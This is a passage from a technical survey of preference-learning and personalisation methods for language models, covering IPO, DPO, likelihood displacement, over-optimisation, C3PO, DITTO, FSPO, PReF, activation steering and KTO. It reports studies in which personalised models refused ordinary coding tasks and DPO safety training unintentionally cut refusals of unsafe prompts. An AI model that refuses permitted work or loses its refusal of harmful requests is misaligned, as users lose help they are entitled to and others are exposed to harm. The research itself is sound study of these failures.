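| 10 | 100% | 51% |

IPO's fixed target can be too small to correct the reference model's ranking. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that even a perfect IPO fit leaves the two answers in the wrong order if the reference model's log-probability for the rejected one is higher by more than 1/(2τ). For example, if the rejected answer starts with a log-probability 8 higher than the chosen one, a shift of 5 leaves it 3 higher, or about 20 times as probable. Gaps of this size are common in long texts. If each token has a probability of 50%, a chosen answer that is 12 tokens longer than the rejected one starts with a log-probability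 about 8 lower.

IPO also controls only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that each answer's own probability can still move far from its value under the reference model.

### When the chosen answer becomes rarer

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls it likelihood displacement when training reduces the loss but makes the chosen answers less probable. This is harmless if the answers that become more probable mean the same thing as the chosen ones, but they can mean the opposite.

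To rule out complicated causes, one experiment used DPO to train models on a single prompt with one-word answers. The prompt asked whether the model would make a certain statement. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen word's probability during training, averaged over several runs.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen word | Other words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes" with different capitals or spacing |
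| Llama 3, 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo, 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | variants of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma, 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

The opposite meanings appeared mainly when the chosen and rejected words were similar. To see why in a simplified case, suppose a model places words on a single scale, with Never at −2, No at −1 and Yes at +1. Training to favour No over Never pushes probability up the scale, and Yes gains most because it is highest. If the model starts at 85% No, 10% Never and 5% Yes, a push of one unit gives 68% No, 3% Never and 29% Yes. A second unit gives 24% No and 76% Yes. The DPO loss falls both times because the ratio of No to Never keeps rising.

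The same principle applies to real models, whose vectors have thousands of dimensions. Subtracting one word's vector from that of a similar word removes most of what they share, and the remaining direction may point towards something unrelated or opposite. In the OLMo runs, the reversal was temporary. "Yes" had gained about 40 percentage points after five updates, but after 25 the largest gains were in variants of "no". A run with few pairs might end before then, so stopping early isn't always safe.

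For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure called the CHES score:

CHES = H_c · H_r − ‖H_c‖².

H_c and H_r are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the chosen and rejected answers. A high score predicts a fall in the chosen answer's probability. In tests that trained on groups of 512 pairs with different scores, the chosen answers' probability fell more in higher-scoring groups and rose in the lowest-scoring ones. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, didn't predict the falls. A user's light correction of a draft therefore doesn't necessarily make a bad pair, even though the two texts look almost identical.

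The most serious failure came from an attempt to make two models safer. The researchers took 435 unsafe prompts, kept about 370 for training, and had each model generate two answers per prompt. Refusals counted as better than compliance, and a reward model broke ties. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. After one epoch of DPO, or about a dozen updates, the refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Results on the test prompts were similar.

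Training on the full set of pairs lowered the refusal rate, but training on only the 5% with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, about 18 pairs, raised it. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but keeping more brought the drop back. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term, which directly raises the probability of the chosen answers, prevented the drop too, but produced a smaller improvement than filtering.

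This complicates the advice to use on-policy data, because two answers from the same model are often alike, and asking a user to choose between near-copies may produce a harmful label. Razin and colleagues filtered pairs only after labelling, but a developer could calculate the score for both possible choices before asking the user, and skip pairs that would score high either way.

Switching to IPO doesn't reliably solve the problem. With IPO, OLMo's probability of "No" still fell from 0.88 to 0.01, although Llama's probability of "Yes" fell only from 0.99 to 0.95. These runs used τ = 0.01 because the probabilities barely moved at higher values. This setting gives a very loose target of 50.

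### Over-optimisation without a reward model

A drop in the probability of the chosen answers is not always a bad sign. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on those answers, so almost any move away from that model makes them less probable on average. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that win rates first rose as the chosen answers became less probable, and then declined.

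The decline is a form of over-optimisation, in which the policy keeps improving on its implicit reward while its answers get worse. The researchers trained Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They tested DPO, IPO and the related method SLiC at seven values of β, with GPT-4 as judge. As the policy moved further from the reference model, its summaries improved up to a point and then got worse. Many runs with a low β did best a quarter of the way through the first epoch, before any pair had come up twice, so repetition couldn't have caused the decline.

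A formula that researchers had already used for RLHF fitted the results well:

quality = d · (a − b log d), where d = √KL(policy ‖ reference).

The constants a and b depend on the model and data, and quality peaks where log d = a/b − 1. The smallest model passed its peak almost immediately. IPO was less prone to the problem, and the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

Over-optimisation happens partly because many different policies can have the same loss. Suppose one user prefers answer A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has compared either with C. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, a policy that gives them 50% each has the same DPO loss as one that gives them 5% each and C 90%, even if C is nonsense.

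A low β also magnifies accidents in the data. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derived the policy that minimises the DPO loss when chosen and rejected answers come independently from two distributions, π_c and π_r:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · [π_c(y|x) / π_r(y|x)]^(1/β).

In a small dataset, an answer can easily turn up twice as often among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones by chance. The formula then doubles that answer's weight at β = 1, and multiplies it by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, at β = 0.1. If the chosen and rejected answers have identical distributions, the ratio is 1 everywhere and there is nothing to learn. In experiments, Pan and colleagues found that better chosen answers consistently improved the trained model, while the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. A user with limited time would therefore do better to improve the chosen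 answers than to collect worse rejected ones.

The usual training statistics don't show when to stop training. For DPO, Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relationship between the win rate and either the loss or the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranks correctly. Finding where the win rate peaks therefore requires new answers and someone to judge them. With 50 comparisons, the margin of error on a win rate near 50% is about 14 percentage points, so a test that small can detect only a large decline.

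Raising β is the simplest way to keep the policy close to the reference model, but it also limits what the policy can learn. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) argues that a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence gives a better trade-off. This penalty grows faster than the KL divergence when the policy assigns high probability to answers that are unlikely under the reference model. The paper also gives a counterexample in which adding a supervised fine-tuning term to DPO fails to prevent over-optimisation.

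Another approach, PEPO, divides the pairs among several adapters and trains each with DPO. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) proves that PEPO is robust to over-optimisation. Splitting is less suited to one user's feedback, because dividing 100 pairs among five adapters would give each only 20.

### When feedback spreads to other prompts

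Training on one pair also affects answers that aren't in it. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that after a single update, answers similar in meaning to the chosen one became more probable, while unrelated answers hardly changed. The paper calls this semantic spillover. This is a problem when the user wanted a change only in certain situations.

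Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, studied feedback such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." Applying it to every message would be overgeneralisation. Their method, Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization (C3PO), turns one such sentence into a training set. One of their examples asks for code without explanations in reply to specific Python questions:

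1. GPT-4 lists categories of prompts to which the feedback might apply, and writes in-scope prompts for them, such as a request for a basic queue class in Python.
2. GPT-4 also writes near-scope prompts, which look related but should get the usual kind of answer. One asks whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing.
3. A general dataset supplies out-of-scope prompts, such as a question about the Haitian revolution.
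4. The model answers every prompt without the feedback. It then revises its in-scope answers to follow the feedback, and each revision becomes the chosen answer in a pair with the original.
5. Training applies DPO to the in-scope pairs and supervised fine-tuning to the model's original answers to the other prompts.

The combined loss is

loss = DPO(in-scope) + λ₁ · SFT(out-of-scope) + λ₂ · SFT(near-scope),

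where SFT is the supervised fine-tuning loss, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly training preserves the old behaviour. For each piece of feedback, the researchers used 960 near-scope and 960 out-of-scope prompts, with some held back for testing.

The method was tested on 100 pieces of feedback with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The first score below measures how much better the replies follow the feedback where it applies, with a maximum of 1. The second measures how much the replies change where the feedback doesn't apply, with 0 meaning no change.

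| Method | Improvement where the feedback applies | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback placed in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| The same, with reasoning about relevance first | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| The same, plus original answers to other prompts | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| DPO on in-scope pairs only | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

C3PO reduced unwanted change by 71% compared with plain DPO and also followed the feedback better. Plain DPO might have done better with a lower learning rate. The rate used was 5 × 10⁻⁵, about five times what Hugging Face suggests for adapters, and C3PO's extra loss terms may have protected it from such large steps. Putting the feedback in the prompt worked best where the feedback applied, but it affected other replies almost as much as plain DPO did.

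GPT-4 wrote half the feedback and most of the test prompts, and scored most of the replies. The results therefore reflect where GPT-4 applies a request, which may differ from where the user would. Someone who asks for shorter emails may or may not want shorter reports, and the request alone doesn't settle which. Asking the user about a few borderline cases could settle this, but it would require extra labels.

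Preserving the old behaviour too strictly can also make a model worse at following feedback where it applies. This happened when Stephan and colleagues made the model match its original probabilities for every token on unrelated prompts. They had more success combining two adapters, each trained on a different piece of feedback. Adding the adapters together preserved both effects almost fully in ten trials. That is encouraging for a user with two requests, but it doesn't show what happens after dozens of updates.

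### Evidence from newer models

Most of the detailed measurements date from 2024 and come from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, but three papers from 2026 still treat the failures as current. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* calls likelihood displacement a critical issue for DPO and its variants, and links it to similar or ambiguous pairs. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* describes a tendency for the probabilities of both answers to fall towards zero. *ACPO* addresses displacement in models that process images as well as text. All three papers propose remedies, which is an incentive to emphasise the problem.

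Displacement can also be slight, as it was in the mathematics runs of Lanchantin and colleagues. The starting model may explain some of the variation. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) cites an analysis in which DPO's behaviour depended strongly on the earlier supervised fine-tuning. It is unclear how often displacement affects the much larger assistants of 2026.

IPO remains in use as a remedy for over-optimisation, for example in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025).

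### Which corrections need more labels

Most of the corrections change the loss or the choice of data, so they need no further human judgements. They have other drawbacks, which matter more when the dataset is small.

| Correction | Extra human labels | Other cost |
|---|---|---|
| Several votes per pair | Yes, one for each added vote | More of the users' time |
| IPO | No | A badly chosen τ can leave answers in the wrong order |
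| Supervised term on chosen answers | No | Another setting to tune |
| Filtering out similar pairs | No | Discarded 95% of the labels in the refusal experiment |
| Collecting pairs with a clearer contrast | Yes | Someone has to find or write suitable answers |
| Stopping at the best win rate | Yes, if people judge the answers | Repeated tests during training |
| Several adapters on separate pairs | No | More computing, and fewer pairs for each adapter |
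| C3PO | No | A capable helper model, which has to guess where the feedback applies |

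## Adapting a model to one user from a handful of examples

Someone who wants a model to write emails the way they do may have half a dozen old emails to show it, but not hundreds of preference pairs. Choosing between two answers also teaches the model little if both are in the same bland style. DITTO, the method in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024), therefore starts from demonstrations and needs fewer than ten. The user can write these from scratch, correct the model's drafts or pick out earlier answers they liked. Other methods first learn how tastes vary across many people, so that a few choices are enough to infer a new user's tastes. The simplest alternative is to put the examples in the prompt without training the model.

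### How DITTO turns demonstrations into pairs

DITTO assumes that the user prefers each demonstration to anything the model would write for the same prompt. Every answer the model generates can then become the rejected half of a preference pair without anyone reading it. Training has four steps:

1. Train an adapter briefly on the demonstrations with supervised fine-tuning. Shaikh and colleagues stop when the loss nears 1, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 37% for each token of a demonstration. Going further would risk memorising the texts. The resulting model is both the starting policy and the reference model.
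2. Sample ten answers from the current policy for each demonstration's prompt.
3. Make ten updates with the DPO loss, each on a batch of about 24 pairs.
4. Return to step 2 with the updated policy, and stop after 40 updates in total.

The pairs come from a ranking of all the texts. The demonstrations are at the top, followed by the current policy's answers and then those of each earlier checkpoint (a saved version of the policy), back to the starting policy. Each batch mixes three kinds of pair:

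- In 70% of pairs, a demonstration beats an answer from the current policy.
- In 20%, a demonstration beats an answer from an earlier checkpoint, so that habits the policy has already dropped stay improbable.
- In 10%, an answer from a later checkpoint beats one from an earlier checkpoint. Without these pairs, training would lower the probability of everything except the few demonstrations.

With seven demonstrations, the model generates 280 answers over the four rounds. All the human effort goes into the chosen answers, and Pan and colleagues found that quality matters most in those answers.

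Some of these pairs will be wrong, so the method relies on the ranking being right on average. A user may occasionally prefer a sampled answer over an email they wrote in a hurry, and a later checkpoint isn't always better than an earlier one. In one test, the second round of sampling slightly lowered the average win rate before further rounds raised it.

Supervised fine-tuning only raises the probability of the demonstrated text, whereas DITTO also lowers the probability of the model's habitual phrases. In principle, it can even produce answers that the user likes better than their own demonstrations. Shaikh and colleagues prove that this happens if

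J(π*) − r_demo > β · [KL(π̂ ‖ π*) − KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref)].

Here J is the RLHF objective, π* is the best policy under it, π̂ is the trained policy and r_demo is the average reward of the demonstrations. The condition holds, for example, if J(π*) is higher than r_demo and the trained policy is closer to the best policy than to the reference model. Nobody can check this for a real user, because the user's true reward is unknown.

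### Tests with 20 authors and 16 users

The first test used existing writing by 20 people. Ten had written emails and blog posts, and ten had written news articles. Shaikh and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each author on seven texts, starting from the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. GPT-4 then compared outputs from different methods and picked the one that sounded more like a text the author had written. GPT-4 is a reasonable but imperfect judge of this, as it identified the right author 82% of the time when given texts by two people on the same topic.

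In the second test, 16 people, many of them PhD students, each chose four email-writing tasks. They wrote two demonstrations for each of two tasks and could edit a GPT-4 draft if they wished. Later they compared outputs for the other two tasks without knowing which method had produced them. One participant replaced a long, flattering request for mentorship advice with a short email asking which faculty members were taking students. For a different mentorship request, the trained model wrote an email asking which programmes were still open and when their deadlines were.

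| Method | Emails and blog posts | News articles | 16 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% | 68.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 56.8% | 73.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-4, examples in the prompt | 63.9% | 53.7% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4, prompt refined by the user | – | – | 46.9% |
| Mistral, examples in the prompt | 46.9% | 40.4% | – |
| GPT-4, no examples | 31.9% | 19.4% | 27.3% |

Each figure is a method's average win rate against all the other methods in that test. DITTO's average over the 20 authors was 77%. In the user study, each method took part in 128 of the 320 comparisons. DITTO won 88 of its comparisons, or 68.8%, and supervised fine-tuning won 71. Only 32 comparisons were between these two methods, so 68.8% is not the rate at which people preferred DITTO to supervised fine-tuning.

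DITTO's lead was statistically significant in every comparison except the one with GPT-4 given examples on the emails and blog posts. On those texts, DITTO was the best method for five of the ten authors, and prompting with examples was best for three.

Removing parts of the method showed which ones matter. These win rates are for the emails and blog posts:

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Full DITTO | 70.1% |
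| No pairs between two checkpoints | 68.1% |
| No pairs with earlier checkpoints' answers below a demonstration | 63.6% |
| All rejected answers sampled at the start | 57.3% |
| Reference model updated in every round | 45.8% |

The last change hurts performance most. When the reference model changes during training, β no longer limits the policy's total drift, and Shaikh and colleagues suspect that the policy then overfits the few demonstrations. The drop from 70.1% to 57.3% supports the earlier argument, made for online DPO, for training on fresh answers, although here no judge labels them.

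Extra demonstrations soon bring less benefit. Compared with a single demonstration, win rates were 5% higher with two, 12% higher with three and 15% higher with seven. DITTO's advantage over prompting tended to be larger when an author's texts were more alike (a correlation of 0.42), so someone who writes very differently to friends and to colleagues may do better with two adapters. Training DITTO on seven demonstrations took about 15 minutes on one data-centre graphics card, compared with two minutes for supervised fine-tuning.

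### Four demonstrations against 500 choices

Shaikh and colleagues also compared demonstrations with ordinary preference pairs. One of the researchers wrote four short emails as demonstrations and labelled 500 pairs of Mistral's answers. Plain DPO on those pairs performed worse than DITTO trained on the four emails, and adding more pairs did not help. In a second version, the pairs came from a model fine-tuned on the four demonstrations. These pairs gave better results, but 500 were still too few to match DITTO.

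Much of the difference comes from what the emails contain. One invited lab mates to get "EYE SCREAM", which the original model would almost never write. When a user picks the better of two polite announcements, the choice doesn't show that they like puns, and DPO can do little to teach the model text that appears in neither answer. A demonstration puts the unusual text directly into the training data.

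Writing the four short demonstration emails also took far less time than making 500 choices, which takes more than four hours at half a minute each. But all the labels came from one person with a distinctive style, and each win rate is based on only 20 comparisons. The result also doesn't apply to tasks that a user can judge but not perform, such as writing a legal contract.

### Lost abilities and switching the adapter off

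Training on a few personal texts can damage unrelated skills. Shaikh and colleagues noticed that their models often refused to write programs, replying "I have no idea how to write code." After training on texts by one randomly chosen author, a model solved 13% of the problems on HumanEval, a programming test, at the first attempt, down from 31%.

To fix this, they used the original model to classify each new task before answering, based on the user's demonstrations, as suited to either the specialised model or the general one. If the task was classified as general, the program switched the adapter off. With this routing, the HumanEval score returned to 31%.

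That score covers only programming tasks, so a router that never used the adapter would have scored the same. Programming tasks are also easy to tell apart from blog posts. A request to draft a technical report would be a harder test, since the user might want their own style, the general model's accuracy or both.

### Learning from many people first

DITTO starts from scratch with each user, even though users' tastes overlap. For example, people who ask for short answers to travel questions probably want short answers about cooking too. Meta-learning uses such patterns by training a model on many small learning problems, here one per person, so that it needs fewer examples to adapt to a new person.

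*Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) applied this to opinion surveys. The method leaves the language model unchanged and adds a small separate network that predicts how a group will rate each possible answer. The network is trained on many groups; for each, it is given some of the group's ratings and has to predict the rest. It can then predict a new group's ratings from 15 or 20 survey questions, with no further training. Its predictions matched real opinions better than the next-best method's, by an average of 7.1% across 22 demographic groups in the United States and 8.4% across 14 countries. It also did best at predicting individuals' answers.

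All of these questions were multiple choice. The network can score a given list of options, but Zhao and colleagues left its use for long written answers to future work.

Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *FSPO*, short for few-shot preference optimization, train the language model itself to interpret a new user's choices. Each training example is built around one simulated user:

1. Put several of the user's labelled preference pairs into the prompt.
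2. Add a new question and take two answers to it, one of which the same user prefers.
3. Apply the IPO loss to those two answers, with the earlier choices as part of the prompt.

The pairs in the prompt might show that a user preferred a museum trip with the children to a bar crawl. For a question about a holiday in Mexico, training then favours a family resort over nightlife in Cancún. For another user, the same two answers may have the opposite labels, so the model can reduce its loss only by using the earlier choices. After training, the weights stay fixed. A new user labels a few pairs, which are added to the prompt with every question.

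The model can also write a description of the user before answering, for example that they value family time and dislike crowds. Training rewards descriptions that are close to the simulated user's true profile. People can read the description, and a program can store it for later questions.

This approach needs preferences from many people. Singh and colleagues used language models to generate over a million synthetic preferences, including those of 1,500 invented users for general questions. The first user profiles were often too vague. A profile that didn't mention food might lead to a preference for vegan cake in one pair of responses and for a steakhouse in another. Whenever a profile left a choice open, GPT-4o picked an answer at random and added a detail to the profile to justify it. This reduced the average uncertainty of the labels from 0.64 to 0.13, on a scale where a coin toss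 scores 0.69.

The table gives win rates against the 3-billion-parameter Llama model from which training started, measured on new simulated users. GPT-4o, which was given each user's profile, judged the answers.

| Method | What the model receives about the user | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, choices in the prompt | 8 choices | 63.2% |
| IPO on all users' preferences together | Nothing | 72.4% |
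| FSPO | 1 choice | 65.7% |
| FSPO | 4 choices | 72.1% |
| FSPO | 8 choices | 82.6% |
| FSPO, writing a description first | Choices | 90.3% |
| Original model, true profile in the prompt | Full profile | 90.9% |

Ordinary IPO reached 72.4% without any information about the individual user, so about two thirds of FSPO's advantage over the original model could come from learning what users in general like. FSPO did no better than ordinary IPO when given four or fewer of the user's choices, and outperformed it only when given eight.

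Singh and colleagues then tested the trained model with 50 real people, who labelled some pairs and judged answers to 11 further questions. FSPO won 68% of comparisons with the original model and 72% with a model that had only supervised fine-tuning. This is good evidence that training on invented users can help real ones. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from personalisation, because the study didn't compare FSPO with ordinary IPO or with the original model given the same labelled pairs. The researchers also controlled the questions and kept the answers similar in length and format.

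Eight choices between pairs of answers can distinguish at most 2⁸, or 256, kinds of user, because each choice has only two possible outcomes. If each answer is 250 words long, the eight pairs also add about 4,000 words to every prompt, unless the program stores a short description instead.

### Describing a user with a few weights

Another approach describes each person by a short list of numbers. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, assume that everyone's reward is a weighted sum of the same few base rewards:

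r_user(x, y) = λ₁φ₁(x, y) + λ₂φ₂(x, y) + … + λ_Jφ_J(x, y).

Each base reward φ measures a quality of an answer, and its weight λ represents how much a user cares about that quality. Suppose φ₁ measures brevity and φ₂ formality, and a user's weights are 2 and −1. An answer that scores 0.9 for brevity and 0.5 for formality has a reward of 2 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.3. One that scores 0.2 and 0.1 has a reward of 0.3. The gap is 1, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts a 73% chance that this user will choose the first answer.

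The method, PReF, learns the base rewards from a table of many users' choices between the same pairs of answers, much as a film service infers shared tastes from its customers' ratings. Nobody has to name in advance the qualities that the rewards measure. When Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 label the learned rewards, the labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness".

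For a new user, PReF keeps the base rewards fixed and estimates only the weights, using logistic regression, a standard statistical problem with a single best solution. Estimating six weights takes far less data than training a whole reward model. In experiments with simulated users, a separate reward model for each person needed about 25 times as many choices to perform equally well. PReF also picks the questions whose answers would reveal most, which reduced the number of choices from over 40 to 15.

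PReF then changes the answers without changing the language model's weights. The simplest way is to sample several answers and return the one with the highest predicted reward for this user. This takes more computation per answer, but one copy of the model can serve all users.

In a study with 28 volunteers, each person made 15 choices, then compared the system's answers with GPT-4o's default answers 15 times. They preferred the system's answers in 67% of these comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 77%. Although the base rewards came entirely from simulated users, they evidently captured some real differences between people. The system could not learn a taste that the base rewards don't cover, such as a dislike of sports metaphors, however many questions the user answered.

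The main obstacle is finding data in which many people judge the same pairs, which is needed to learn the base rewards. Shenfeld and colleagues found that most public datasets lack this overlap, so they simulated the missing judgements. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) continues this line of work, also inferring each person's reward from a few of their choices.

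### Steering the model's internal activity

*UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) also leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it uses activation steering, which changes the model's internal computation as it writes. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, or vector, for every token. Adding a suitable vector to one layer's output can make the text more formal or more detailed, for instance.

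UPSHIFT derives the vector from ordinary conversations in which the user asks for changes, such as "make it shorter" or "show the derivation":

1. For each past conversation, average a layer's vectors over the model's first reply, and do the same for its final reply.
2. Subtract the first average from the second. The difference reflects what the user's requests changed.
3. Average these differences over all the user's conversations. Changes specific to one topic should tend to cancel out, while repeated requests remain.
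4. When the user asks something new, add a small multiple of the result at the same layer as the model writes.

The tests used 40 simulated users based on public LinkedIn profiles, each with 60 past four-round conversations. On new topics, an AI judge preferred the steered answers. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the best setting raised the Elo rating from 1364 to 1605, a gap that corresponds to winning about 80% of direct comparisons. The 32-billion-parameter version improved by a similar amount.

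Most of this improvement may not be specific to the user. For five of the users, Wang and colleagues compared the user's own vector with vectors from other users. The user's own vector was only 32 to 72 Elo points better on the smaller model and 37 to 105 on the larger, which corresponds to winning about 55% to 65% of comparisons. If many simulated users ask for similar changes, such as more concrete advice, one user's vector will also help the others.

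Sixty conversations are also more than a handful, although the user gives this feedback while working. Training on follow-up messages uses the same kind of feedback but changes the model's weights. A single steering vector takes almost no storage, but it applies equally to every request, so it can't make emails shorter and reports longer. It also requires access to the model's internal activity, which companies don't provide when they offer a model only through a text interface.

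### Putting the examples in the prompt

Training on a user's examples would be unnecessary if a current model could do as well with the same examples in its prompt. Shaikh and colleagues found that prompting did worse, but they used the GPT-4 of 2023 and 2024. In results from 2025 and 2026, prompting still falls short at copying an individual's style. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) gave models a few writing samples and a neutral summary of what to write, and concluded that the models still struggle to imitate everyday authors.

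Sawant (2026) measured the shortfall for 50 bloggers in *PersonalBench*. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model wrote posts from neutral summaries, with or without five of the blogger's own posts in the prompt. A separate network trained to recognise authors scored how closely the generated posts resembled the blogger's real writing.

| Texts compared with a blogger's real posts | Similarity |
|---|---|
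| Model, no examples | 0.484 |
| Model, five posts in the prompt | 0.508 |
| Posts by a different blogger | 0.626 |
| Other posts by the same blogger | 0.756 |

Even with the examples, the model's posts resembled the blogger's writing less than a random other blogger's posts did. Replacing the examples with a written style profile gave a score of 0.502. More examples may not help. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried up to 20 excerpts per author in the prompt, and performance peaked at five.

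The examples had some effect. Among the model's posts, the network could usually match each one to the blogger it was meant to imitate. Its similarity score also reflects every trace of machine writing, including traces a reader might not notice or mind. An AI judge classified 31% of the posts written with examples as possibly the blogger's, up from 22% without them, but did the same for only 30% of the blogger's real posts. Sawant expects that closing the gap will require training, but the study didn't include a trained model.

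*Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (Popp, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares training with prompting, using three abstracts by each scientist and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. A program tried to identify the author of each new abstract. It succeeded for 53.2% of the real abstracts and 31.0% of those the model wrote with no information about the author. It could identify some of the latter because scientists tend to stick to their own topics. With a fine-tuned adapter, the rate rose to 49.8%, closing 85% of the gap between those two figures. This adapter was trained on many authors at once and still received the three examples in its prompt, so it had learned how to use examples, much as FSPO does.

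However, fine-tuning made the generated abstracts less fluent. The best balance came from a hypernetwork, a second network that predicts the weights of an author's adapter from the three abstracts, so a new author needs no training run.

Fine-tuning can imitate a writer very well when there is far more text to train on. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports that readers preferred fine-tuned models' output to expert human writers' work. The researchers trained 30 versions of GPT-4o, each on one living author's books, and a single book typically has 50,000 to 80,000 words. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) calculates that such fine-tuning used 583 times as many tokens as prompting. These results are therefore little guide to how well fine-tuning would work for a user with only five emails.

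Prompting does better when a preference is easy to put into words. In the FSPO experiment, the untrained model with the user's true profile in its prompt did as well as the best trained model, although the judge used that same profile. Stephan and colleagues also found that a plain instruction in the prompt worked best where the feedback applied, but it affected other replies too.

People often can't describe their own preferences fully. When DITTO's participants refined their own prompts for GPT-4, the results did slightly worse than giving it their four example emails. Shenfeld and colleagues tested instructions that participants in PRISM, a large survey of chatbot users, had written for themselves. Answers that followed these instructions won 62% of comparisons with ordinary answers, while PReF's answers won 77% after five choices and 80% after ten. AI models simulated both the choices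 and the verdicts, so the gap might be narrower or wider with real users.

None of these studies compares training with prompting on a leading model from late 2026, which may follow examples much better than the small open models used in most of the tests. Trying a prompt first takes little effort, and the prompt can be reused unchanged with a newer model, whereas an adapter or steering vector works only with the model it was made for.

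## Learning from ratings and from what users write next

Most people who use an AI assistant never compare two answers or supply samples of their writing. Some click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Many more type their next message, which may be a complaint such as "shorter, please". Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains a model on ratings of single answers. Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI) uses the complaint to rewrite the answer, then pairs the rewrite with the original as a preference pair. Self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO) measures how the user's reply changes the probability the model assigns to each word of its original answer, so it needs no rewrite.

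### How often users give feedback

Jin and colleagues found that 26.5% of user messages in WildChat were new attempts with feedback and 1.25% were praise. At those rates, someone who sends 20 messages a day gives about five corrections or clarifications a day, but praises the model only once every four days. Most feedback comes late in a conversation, and new attempts with feedback make up 83% of messages after the fifth turn. These messages average 272 characters, compared with 725 for an opening request.

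Excluding opening requests, which can't contain feedback, raises the share in Jin and colleagues' count to 36%. Other counts of the same collection differ widely. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, had a language model classify 10,000 follow-up messages and found 17% negative, 1% positive and 82% neutral. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in the second message of 30.

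Much of the disagreement probably comes from how each study defines feedback. Jin and colleagues count "give me 20 more make them creative" as feedback, although it is also a request for something new. Automatic classifiers can also miss feedback. When Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on their hand-labelled conversations, it found only 36% of the feedback. Praise is rare in all three studies.

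### How KTO learns from a single rating

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based their method on prospect theory, a theory from behavioural economics. It holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to some reference point, and that losses weigh more heavily than gains of the same size. KTO needs only a prompt, one answer and a mark of good or bad. With r = log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], the loss is

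- for a good answer: λ_D · [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))]
- for a bad answer: λ_U · [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))]

averaged over all rated answers. Training therefore raises r for good answers and lowers it for bad ones. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much desirable and undesirable answers count.

DPO compares each answer with the other one in its pair. KTO has no second answer, so its point of comparison is z₀, the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. Calculating z₀ exactly would require sampling many new answers, which is slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it. They match each prompt in a batch with the answer to a different prompt, average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replace any negative average with zero.

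This reference point discourages changes that ignore the prompt. Suppose training makes cheerful text more probable after every prompt. The log-ratio of a cheerful answer with a thumbs-up rises, but so do the log-ratios of cheerful answers matched with the wrong prompts. Since z₀ rises as well, r − z₀ hardly grows and the loss barely falls. To lower the loss substantially, the policy has to learn what made the answer good for that prompt.

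### Many thumbs-up and few thumbs-down

Suppose a shop's AI assistant has collected 900 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down ratings. At the start of training, the loss has the same slope for every rated answer, so if all answers are weighted equally, the good ones have nine times as much total influence as the bad ones. Training would mostly reinforce what the model already does.

Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weights that satisfy

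1 ≤ (λ_D · n_D) / (λ_U · n_U) ≤ 1.5,

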